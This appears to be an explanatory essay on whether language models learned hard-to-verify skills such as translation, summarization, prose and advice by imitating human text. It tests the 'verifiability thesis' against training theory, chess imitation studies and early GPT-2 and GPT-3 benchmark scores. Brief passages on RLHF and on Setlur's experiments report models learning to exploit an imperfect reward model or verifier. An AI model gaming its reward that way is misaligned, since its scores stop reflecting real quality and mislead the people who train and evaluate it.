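# Hard-to-verify skills that language models learned early by imitating human text

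## The verifiability claim and the skills that appear to contradict it

Language models are programs that learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of human writing. Some of the first skills they learned are hard for people to grade. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, learned only by predicting the next word of web pages. It could still do rudimentary summarization and translation, according to the company's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) got it to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", at the end. The results were crude, but they resembled summaries, even though nobody had scored the model's summaries during training.

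People still disagree about what makes a summary good. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), annotators compared human summaries with those of five recent models without knowing which was which. They judged the human summaries better on information and faithfulness to the source, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 better on coherence. Several earlier studies had found that readers preferred model summaries, and one concluded that conventional research on summarization had become unnecessary. Liu and colleagues attribute those preferences to the studies' use of a single overall verdict, which lets smooth prose make up for missing content. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own annotators also ranked the summaries overall and placed the human one above the model's between 66% and 90% of the time, depending on the model.

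These skills appear to contradict a widely held claim about AI, that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. On this view, AI masters easily checked tasks first. We can call this claim the "verifiability thesis".

### Wei's and Karpathy's statements

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gave the thesis a precise form in July 2025. He starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, as with a sudoku. His "verifier's law" has two parts. The ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. How verifiable a task is depends on five conditions:

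- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what the good solutions are.
- Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Preparation can make a task more verifiable. Reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but once someone has written a good set of test cases, a computer can check any new solution quickly.

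Wei argues for his law through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. He equates being able to check solutions with being able to build an environment for this kind of training. When all five conditions hold, developers can take many training steps and get a lot of signal from each. This is a good reason to expect fast progress on checkable tasks, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress on the rest, because a model might get its signal from something other than a score. Wei's appeal to benchmarks has the same gap. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that virtually all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But as he acknowledges, a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. The solved benchmarks therefore include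 few hard-to-verify tasks and provide little evidence about how AI does on them.

Andrej Karpathy made a similar claim in *Verifiability*, published in November 2025. He argues that traditional software automates what a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate what somebody can verify. His test is whether an AI can "practice" the task, which requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (some automated process can score any attempt). Unlike Wei, he does not require people to agree on what a good result is. One of his examples of a verifiable goal is the time people spend watching videos, which a company can measure exactly whether or not anyone thinks the videos are good.

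Karpathy allows for exceptions. He writes that skill at a task nobody can verify has to come from generalization or "via weaker means like imitation". He expects such skills, including creative and strategic ones, to lag. In an April 2026 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy contrasts code, where unit tests either pass or fail, with writing, which is much harder to judge. He also attributes the progress in code to its greater value to business customers, which earns it the largest share of AI developers' attention. This second reason would produce some of the same pattern even if verifiability made no difference.

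### The stages of training

Language models learn by imitation and by scoring at different stages of training. Imitation comes first, in pretraining, which traditionally takes the most computation. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the next-token loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. Pretraining has no grader, which is a procedure that scores an output for quality. The loss measures only how well the model predicted what a person wrote, regardless of how good the writing is. But some of the text contains demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing a task, even though nobody made them for training. For example, Radford and colleagues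 found passages in GPT-2's training data where a writer quotes a French phrase and then gives the English.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and eventually to facts about the calendar for 2009. A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals.

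Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation, since it uses the same next-token loss on a chosen set of requests and good responses. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 examples by Lambert's count. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, most of which came from other models.

Training first uses a grader in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model gives each response a number r. The usual formula puts the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses with a higher r. Developers add a penalty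 for straying too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates people's judgment and optimizing hard against it yields responses that score well without being better. This method doesn't require an objective standard. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes it as inferring a hidden reward from human preferences that are noisy and may differ from person to person. So developers can use reinforcement learning on a task even if it fails several of Wei's conditions.

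*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, its name. RLVR replaces the reward model with what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls a "deterministic rule-based verifier". The model earns a reward only if, for example, its answer to a math problem matches the key, or its poem follows an instruction to start every sentence with the letter g. Preference training and RLVR had different effects on the scores of the largest Tülu 3 model. Preference training (in this case a variant that skips the separate reward model) raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model judges chat answers, from 30.4% to 49.8%, but its score on the MATH benchmark fell from 63.4% to 59.9%. RLVR then raised the MATH score to 67.3% and the win rate only to 51.4%.

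In a December 2025 review, Karpathy called RLVR the new major stage of training. Training has become more complicated since then. Lambert describes developers in 2026 who train many specialist models, each with a lot of reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them all. It is hard to tell which stage taught such a model a given skill. Early models that were only pretrained are clearer evidence of what models learn by imitating human text, even though they were much worse.

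### What makes a task hard to verify

A skill can be hard to verify for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Sometimes there is no agreed standard, as Liu and colleagues note of clinical summaries. In *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025), two annotators who summarized Norwegian news differed subtly in how strictly they kept to a length, and annotators also approached the work differently. Text simplification lacks an agreed standard too. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) points out that what counts as simple depends on the reader's education and knowledge of the topic. Extra raters help little here, because they improve the estimate of average taste without establishing a correct answer.

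In other cases, including much advice, the standard is clear enough but the outcome takes a long time to appear. Wei's example is a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test.

Checking can also be slow and expensive, even when the facts are available. Wei observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. For summaries, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that human grading of even 100 samples per model can take up to several weeks and requires experts, who are expensive.

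Judges can also be noisy, even when a question has a right answer, or nearly so, such as whether a summary contains an invented detail. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the crowd workers who looked for such details passed the attention checks, and many of them marked too much. Adding raters reduces this sort of error but costs more. Model judges are cheaper but make errors of their own. In a small comparison of 20 pairs of stories in *Frankentext* (2025), a model's verdicts correlated with people's at only 0.22 for development and about 0.41 for plot and creativity. The people agreed with one another more than with the model.

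Noise also varies a good deal by task. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured agreement between human raters on an index where 1 is complete agreement. Translation scored around 0.88 or higher on all four qualities the raters judged. Paraphrasing scored between 0.70 and 0.77, and summarization dropped to 0.68 on clarity.

### Five skills against Wei's conditions

Fluent prose, translation, summarization, stylistic imitation and advice seem to contradict the thesis most strongly. They meet Wei's conditions to very different degrees. Nobody has measured most of what follows, so the ratings are largely judgments.

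| Skill | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent prose | Partly: readers agree on bad grammar, less on good style | Partly: a sentence takes seconds, a story much longer | Partly: model judges can read in bulk but are poor stand-ins for readers | Partly: verdicts on stories vary with the judge | Yes: readers can put drafts in order |
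| Translation | Mostly: the source text fixes the meaning, though several wordings may be right | Mostly: a bilingual reader can check a sentence in seconds | Mostly: a program can compare outputs with a reference translation, if crudely | Mostly: raters agree closely | Yes: some errors are plainly worse than others |
| Summarization | Partly: inventing facts is wrong, but readers differ on what to keep | No: the judge has to read the source first | Partly: automatic scores exist, but careful grading needs experts | Partly: raters agree less on clarity than on other qualities | Partly: the order changes with the quality in question |
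| Stylistic imitation | Partly: the original author sets the target, but which features matter is open | Mostly: a reader who knows the author can tell quickly | Partly: few readers know any given author well | Partly: the verdict depends on how well the judge knows the author | Yes: some imitations are closer than others |
| Advice | No: the best choice depends on what the person wants | No: results may take months or years | No: every test needs somebody to follow the advice | No: luck and circumstance also affect the result | No: nobody sees how the rejected advice would have turned out |

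Translation is the weakest of these counterexamples, because it comes close enough to Wei's conditions that a defender of the thesis could call it checkable. Advice fails every condition, so a model that gave good advice without training against a grader would be strong evidence against the thesis. But the lack of a check also makes it hard to establish that the advice is good. Lambert gives two replies to a person who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One is blunt advice to practice, sleep and stop overthinking. The other is a sympathetic suggestion to do a single quick run-through and then rest. Most people could immediately say which reply they would prefer, but their preference doesn't show which one leads to a better presentation. We can therefore safely claim only that early models wrote plausible advice.

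This problem affects the other skills too, if less severely. The harder a skill is to verify, the more it would count against the thesis, but the harder it is to show that a model has it. Even a clear success might not refute a narrower thesis that covers only what reinforcement learning can add beyond human examples. Either way, the first question is how good language models became at each of these skills by imitating human text, before anyone trained them against a grader for it.

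## Theory: what predicting human text can and cannot teach

The next-token loss for a whole text is the average of the penalties for its tokens. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gave to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. We can work this out for the sentence "The soup was too salty." Suppose each word is one token, the period is another, and the model gave them these (made-up) probabilities:

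| Token | Probability | Penalty (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| soup | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| was | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| too | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| salty | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| . | 0.6 | 0.51 |

The penalties add up to 16.9, and dividing by six gives a loss of 2.8. "Soup" contributes the most because so many other nouns could have followed "The". Training then adjusts the model slightly so that it would give these tokens higher probabilities next time.

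Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a total penalty of 16.9 means the model gave the whole sentence a probability of about 45 in a billion. Predicting each next token well is therefore statistically equivalent to predicting whole documents well, as Cao and Vempala (2025) note in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. The model produces one token at a time, but it can lower its loss by using anything that makes a token more predictable, including a fact from several pages earlier.

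### How demonstrations in passing teach a task

GPT-2's training data included the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", translated in the text as "Patented without government warranty". A model that knows no French might give each of the four English words a probability of 0.001, for a total penalty of 27.6. A model that can translate might give each word 0.3, for a total of 4.8. Training changes the model in ways that lower the penalty, and one of those ways is to get better at translation, even if nobody has labeled the passage as a translation.

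The model could also lower the penalty by memorizing this passage, but that would help only where the same phrase came up again, while some ability to translate would help with every passage of this kind. The advantage of a general skill over memorization grows as the demonstrations become more varied.

Radford and colleagues put this in terms of conditional probability. Learning a single task means estimating p(output | input), such as the probability of a French sentence given an English one. A system that does many tasks must also condition on the task, so it estimates p(output | input, task). Engineers have often built the task into the system, for example with a separate component for each language. In ordinary text, the task is part of the text. When a news article precedes "TL;DR:" and a summary, the article is the input, "TL;DR:" specifies the task and the summary is the output. On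 an advice forum, a person's problem is the input, the reply is the output, and the page layout indicates that a reply comes next. A language model already estimates the probability of each token given everything before it, so it can learn all of these tasks with the same loss.

Radford and colleagues also argue that this loss includes the loss used in supervised training. A supervised translation system minimizes the same loss but counts only the tokens of the translation. The next-token loss counts those tokens along with all the others, so a model that predicted everything as well as possible would also predict translations as well as possible. No real model predicts that well. In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. The slowness is unsurprising, because translations make up a tiny share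 of web text and a model of limited size can usually lower its loss more by improving at something common.

If this account is right, how early a model learns a skill depends on how often people write down examples of it and how much the skill helps predict text. Neither of these is among Wei's five conditions. People have published vast amounts of prose and a lot of advice, but probably far fewer complete records of somebody finding a bug in a large program, even though tests could check the result.

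### Passing checks that nobody wrote

Cao and Vempala proved a theorem that helps explain how a model can learn to meet standards without a grader. They consider a "distinguisher", a program that looks at the next k tokens after some passage and outputs 1 if it detects a flaw and 0 if it doesn't. Its advantage, α, is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's text than for human text. The core of the proof has four steps:

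1. Suppose a distinguisher has an advantage of α over the model.
2. Build a new model by multiplying the probability of every continuation the distinguisher flags by e^(−α), and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. The new model predicts human text better, with a loss lower by at least α²/(4k).
4. So if a slightly larger model can't achieve a noticeably lower loss, no distinguisher up to a certain size has a noticeable advantage.

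The distinguisher only has to exist in principle, so nobody has to write it or even think of it. It might test whether verbs agree with their subjects, or whether a summary is about the same person as the article. If a program of limited size could detect that a model gets such things wrong more often than people do, the model's loss could be lower.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any actual model writes well. It covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than today's language models use, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. The required network size grows moderately with k, but the bound on the network's running time grows exponentially. A distinguisher able to judge whether a novel is good might also be enormous, and the model would have to be even larger.

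The third step also shows that a visible flaw can have little effect on the loss. If a distinguisher has an advantage of 10 percentage points over stretches of 25 tokens, the formula implies only that fixing the flaw lowers the loss by at least 0.0001. Two models with almost the same loss could therefore differ in ways that readers notice.

Some text is impossible to predict well even though it was easy to write. Cao and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Its author can choose two primes and multiply them, but the model gets the product first and has to factor it, which is probably infeasible for large enough numbers. This example doesn't fit the verifiability thesis well, because multiplying the factors checks the answer almost instantly. Prose may pose a similar difficulty, since an author may write an essay's opening last, after working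 out the conclusion, while the model has to predict the opening without seeing the drafts.

### Likeness to human text and quality

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. Suppose that 70% of people give a bad answer to a question and 30% give a good one. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 0.1 to the bad answer and 0.9 to the good one has an average loss of 1.64. Training would therefore pull the second model back toward what people usually write, making it worse at answering the question.

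Developers can improve the result by choosing better text. To train GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected only web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. They took the score as a rough sign that other people had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny". Human judgments of quality therefore influenced GPT-2's pretraining, but the Reddit users were judging whole pages and weren't thinking about translation or summarization. Within the selected pages, the loss gave well-written sentences no more weight than bad ones.

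The relevant frequencies are those among people who would have written the preceding text, so they change with context. A careful question in a medical journal gets different answers from the same question on a joke site. This is why a model can write both good and bad prose, and why the wording of a request affects the quality of the response.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that mainstream language models now predict the next word much more accurately than people do, and attributes this partly to their better memory for their training text and for the preceding words. But predicting bad answers accurately means giving them high probabilities, so a model could predict the next word of an average essay better than anyone and still write average essays.

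A set of demonstrations can also teach something that no single demonstration contains. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only on examples that disproved false mathematical statements. Before this training, the model recognized true theorems 27% of the time. Afterward, it never did under the same prompt, and instead produced supposed counterexamples to them. When asked explicitly whether each statement was true or false, it called 70% of the true ones false. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check then raised its success on true theorems to 65% with the first prompt and 84% with the second.

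Advice on the internet is probably one-sided in a similar way, since people who don't know the answer to a stranger's question usually don't reply. A model trained on the replies gets many examples of people giving advice and few of people deciding that they shouldn't. Unlike in the mathematical case, developers have no automatic check that would correct this.

### The imitation ceiling

This suggests that imitation has a limit, which we can call the "imitation ceiling". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, states this strongly, saying that a model that imitates a demonstrator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". This is reasonable if the model copies one person exactly. But pretraining uses text by millions of people, and their mistakes can cancel out.

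Suppose many translators work on the same sentences. Each sentence has one correct translation, which each translator has a 60% chance of producing, and five incorrect ones, each with an 8% chance. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly and samples from them will be right 60% of the time, the same as each translator. But if it always picks the most likely translation, it will be right every time, because the correct translation is more common than any single error.

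Developers can also go only part of the way, by adjusting a setting called the temperature, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, the probability of the correct translation in our example rises from 60% to about 92%, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. Changing the temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, and it requires no information about which translation is correct.

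This fails if most translators make the same mistake. The French word "actuellement" means "currently", but it looks like "actually". Suppose that a quarter of the sentences contain such a trap, and that only 24% of translators avoid it. On the other sentences, 72% of translations are right and the errors are scattered, so each translator is right 60% of the time overall. A model that picks the most likely output will get all the ordinary sentences right and all the traps wrong. Its 75% total is higher than any translator's, but it does worse than they do on the traps. More text from the same translators wouldn't help, because "actually" would still be the most common choice.

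Picking a language model's most likely output may or may not improve its prose. It should remove typos, bad grammar and other slips that vary from writer to writer, but good writers also differ in ways that aren't errors. If a hundred good novelists each began a story differently, each opening would have a low probability, and the most likely opening might be a cliché that many weaker writers use. With advice, picking the most common answer would filter out eccentric suggestions but keep popular misconceptions.

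### Chess models that beat the players they copied

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can surpass the people it imitates. They chose chess because it has well-established measures of skill. Their data came from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three models, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned to predict the next character in written records of the games. Its training text included the moves and the final result, but not the players' ratings, the board or the rules.

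Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, where the model almost always picks its most likely move, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500. Both therefore surpassed every player in their training data, the 1000 model by nearly 500 points. The 1500 model did not surpass the players in its own data.

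Zhang and colleagues also proved that a low temperature is necessary to outperform the best expert in a simplified version of this setting, where every expert is equally likely to respond to every situation. If a model makes each choice exactly as often as the experts do, its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's. A low temperature works like a majority vote among the experts, which beats the best expert only if the most popular choice is good enough in enough situations.

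In the games, voting helped most in a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the 1000 model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The researchers attribute this to weak players often playing reasonably until they make a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders.

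This may also explain the 1500 model's results. Among positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied most in the 1000 dataset, less in the 1300 dataset, and least in the 1500 dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player can be thought of as a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player can't be thought of as a 2000-rated player who does the same. The 2000-rated player may know things that few people in the data know, and a vote among those people can't supply that knowledge.

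The study shows that a model trained by imitation can exceed the level of its best demonstrator. It also notes that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Chess has clear winners, and the study used them to measure the models, though not to train them. It found that low temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but those questions have reference answers. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on essays, and it would be difficult because essayists don't have ratings.

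### Learning from the right people

A model can benefit from many sources when their errors are outvoted, and also when people write mostly about what they know. Most people are wrong about some points of law, but lawyers write more about law than most people do. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on short texts that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, then tested it on the facts. When the experts made independent errors, a model trained on 100 experts got over 80% of the facts right, even though each expert knew only 20%. In another experiment, the experts knew different areas and tended to write about what they knew. With enough experts, the model was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

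The second result suggests how a model can avoid the false-friend problem. It can learn to translate "actuellement" correctly, even though most people would get it wrong, if professionals write most published translations. The model's accuracy depends on who writes about a subject and how often, so accuracy fell when Abreu and colleagues made the experts write more about topics they didn't know.

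It is unclear whether advice meets this condition. Doctors and lawyers write a good deal about their fields, but anyone can write about careers or relationships, and the people who write the most may be the most confident rather than the best informed. Years of giving advice also may not produce expertise, because someone who advises a stranger to change jobs rarely finds out how it went, whereas a translator can often discover that a translation was wrong.

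Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model can go further beyond its sources by combining facts that no single expert knows in full. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that place. A larger model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. So models can combine what different people know, but in this experiment they did this much less reliably than they gave the best-informed answer to a single question.

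### Do small errors add up?

The theory of imitation learning offers another reason to doubt that copying is enough. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studied programs that learn to play video games by copying an expert. During training, the program sees only situations the expert got into. If it makes a mistake while playing by itself, it may end up in a situation the expert never faced, and make further mistakes because it has no example to follow.

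Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a program departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, compared with Tε if errors did not compound. They also give a formula for a sequence-prediction problem where errors compound this way. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a sequence of 500 steps, the formula gives about 92 mistakes, while Tε is half a mistake.

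One remedy, called DAgger, is to let the program act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and add the answers to the training data. In writing, this would mean having people continue the model's own flawed drafts. Pretraining doesn't include this step, so the theory seems to predict that a language model's prose will deteriorate as it gets longer.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this quadratic growth is avoidable, because it depends on how one measures error in training. The earlier analysis counts wrong steps and assumes the worst possible consequences of each. Foster and colleagues instead analyze the logarithmic loss, which language models use. Keeping this loss low limits how far the model's entire sequences differ from the expert's. If the total reward for a sequence is bounded, the amount of data required need not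 increase with the sequence's length.

This result also requires a model that can represent the expert's behavior and that uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The strongest version requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, which writers don't. With a variable expert, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

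Whether the model can represent the expert matters in practice. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) created an expert by applying reinforcement learning to a small model. They then trained a fresh copy of the small model on the expert's answers to number puzzles and math problems. The copy matched the expert, and practicing with feedback from the expert did not improve it further. But when a model of three billion parameters imitated the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of a set of school math problems, it fell well short of that expert.

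Whether a language model can represent a human writer is an open question. People draw on experiences, conversations and discarded drafts that never appear in their text, and a model may be unable to write as they do without them. This could keep it below the level of its best sources no matter how much they wrote. This problem is separate from compounding error, which now seems a weak reason to doubt that imitation can produce good long texts.

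### Copying compared with training against a verifier

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) give the strongest theoretical result in favor of verification in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. They compare two ways of improving a pretrained model. In the "verifier-free" approach, the model learns to imitate n correct solutions by an expert. In the "verifier-based" approach, the model instead produces n solutions of its own, and an annotator scores each one. Either way, the trained model may use up to H tokens on a problem. It scores one point for every token left after it reaches the correct solution, so if H is 1,000 and the model finds the solution after 300 tokens, it scores about 700.

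Setlur and colleagues prove that any copying method can fall short of its expert by an amount proportional to H/√n. For a simple verifier-based method, the shortfall is at most proportional to H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, the two amounts are 100 and 1, ignoring constants. As data and computation grow together, the gap between the two methods grows as √H.

Some correct solutions go straight to the answer, while others try several dead ends first. Without scores to show which solutions are better, a model that copies them learns the dead ends as well.

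The proof needs two conditions on the pretrained model. Its solutions to a given problem must vary a lot in how much reward they earn (heterogeneity), and it must have a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its own average (anti-concentration). Otherwise there would be nothing good for the verifier to find. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues more generally that later training depends on "coverage", the probability that the pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, and that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage even where the loss is a poor guide to performance. If a model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one, which a person or program then has to pick out.

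Setlur and colleagues tested their theory on the MATH benchmark with Llama models of three and eight billion parameters. Reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation, so their verifier-based method sampled many solutions and chose one with a trained verifier. With the same amount of training data, this method used computation about eight times as efficiently as copying. About a quarter of the correct solutions were far enough above average to satisfy the second condition. Copying scored about two percentage points higher than the verifier-based method on problems where the solutions varied little, but nearly five points lower where they varied the most.

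The assumptions hold much less well for prose and advice:

- **Reward.** The proof requires a solution to stay correct once the model has found it. An essay has no such point, because a bad paragraph can spoil a good beginning. The same is true of advice if it ends with a harmful suggestion.
- **Accurate scores.** The annotator in the proof gives true scores, and the verifier learns to predict them more accurately as n grows. Nobody can supply true scores for most advice, and readers' scores for prose are only rough.
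- **Variation.** This probably does hold. A model's drafts of the same essay differ in quality, and some are better than its average. Its suggestions to the same person presumably differ in quality too, although it may be impossible to tell which are best.
- **Equal amounts of data.** The proof gives both methods n examples. In pretraining, the model sees far more human prose than anyone could ever score, so copying could have a large advantage in quantity that the theorem leaves out.

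The accuracy of the scores is the most important of these. In a simpler experiment by Setlur and colleagues, where models had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens, reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the token budget became large, and then began to fall behind. The researchers think the verifier had become less accurate and the model had learned to exploit its errors. This could happen much sooner with a verifier that is inaccurate from the start, as one for prose might be.

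The theorem's verifier can be a program such as a test suite, but Setlur and colleagues also count trained reward models as verifiers, so training on human preferences is a verifier-based method too. The result might carry over at least roughly to prose, where readers' enjoyment is a large part of what makes the writing good. For advice, even if every other assumption held, the theorem would show only that training on preferences works better than copying for producing advice that people like.

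## Early tests of translation and summarization, and the graders behind them

Translation and summarization are the two skills that were scored from the start. Researchers had worked on both for decades, so by 2019 they had public test sets with human-written answers and programs that compared a system's output with those answers. Advice and stylistic imitation had no comparable tests. But the programs measured quality poorly, so the early scores need some interpretation.

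### GPT-2's translations and summaries

Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to translate by giving it a list of examples in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. The model continued with its most likely tokens, and they took the first sentence it generated as the translation. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with one by a human translator.

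GPT-2 scored 5 when translating from English to French, slightly worse than a program that replaced each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5. This beat several earlier systems that had also learned without parallel text (text paired with its translation), but the best such system scored 33.5.

Even these scores surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, about 500 times less than developers usually gave to systems of this kind. Radford and colleagues attribute the better score for translating into English to the model's strong command of English. If it could work out roughly what a French sentence was about, it could fill in much of the rest.

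To test summarization, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, had the model write 100 tokens, and kept the first three sentences. They scored these with ROUGE, a family of metrics that measure overlap with a human summary. The table gives the average of three ROUGE scores.

| Method | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Best system at the time, trained for this task | 32.75 |
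| The first three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| An earlier neural network trained for this task | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

GPT-2's summaries barely outscored three random sentences from the article. They tended to focus on the end of the article and mixed up details such as how many cars were in a crash. Radford and colleagues judged the model's performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able." But removing "TL;DR:" from the prompt lowered the score by 6.4 points, so the model had learned something about what usually follows that phrase.

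The table also gives a reason to distrust ROUGE. Copying the start of the article scored only 1.2 points below the best system. Copying is a reasonable strategy because news writers put the main facts first, but a developer could hardly use this score to tell an excellent summary from copied opening sentences.

### GPT-3 and translation without parallel text

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. About 93% of the words in its training data were English. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it much as Radford and colleagues had tested GPT-2, with example translations in the prompt and no further training. It received these BLEU scores:

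| Language | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 39.2 | 32.6 |
| German | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| Romanian | 39.5 | 21.0 |

The score on the same French-English test had risen from 11.5 to 39.2 in little more than a year. GPT-3 was about equally good at translating all three languages into English. It was worse at translating out of English, where it remained well behind systems trained on parallel text.

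One possible explanation is that GPT-3 had read too little French to write it well. Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural machine translation with generative language models only*, tested this on four smaller models of the GPT-3 family. They gave each model three example translations, which GPT-3 itself had written. Larger models did better, and every model was better into English:

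| Parameters | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 350 million | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| 760 million | 13.1 | 20.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.3 | 23.0 |

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own translations and improved it further by a method called backtranslation:

1. Take a French sentence from ordinary French text.
2. Have the model translate it into English, perhaps badly.
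3. Train the model to produce the original French sentence when given that English.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and repeat with the improved model.

The model's mistakes end up in the input, while the output it learns to produce is a sentence from existing text. The method therefore needs neither a human translator nor a grader. Han and colleagues split a standard collection of translated sentences in half and used only the English from one half and only the French from the other, about 20 million sentences in each language, so that no sentence was paired with its translation. After 40 rounds, the largest of the four models scored 39.1 into French, previously the weaker direction, and 35.4 into English. Starting from GPT-3's translations and adding more text raised the score into French to 42.1, a record for systems without parallel text.

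Han and colleagues conclude that the models already knew much more French than their first scores suggested. The extra French sentences probably taught them some French, but the gap had already reversed after the first, relatively small batch of backtranslations.

The same experiments provide some evidence for the theory that picking likely outputs removes scattered errors. The largest model scored 9.3 when translating from French to English at a sampling temperature of 1, and 23.0 when it always picked the most likely token. However, some of the errors this removed may have been the model's own rather than copied from people.

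### Incidental bilingualism

These models learned to translate without being specifically trained to do so. To find out how, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the 780 billion tokens of training data for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They searched for "incidental bilingualism", meaning text that mixes languages but was not included for that reason, and covered English paired with 44 other languages.

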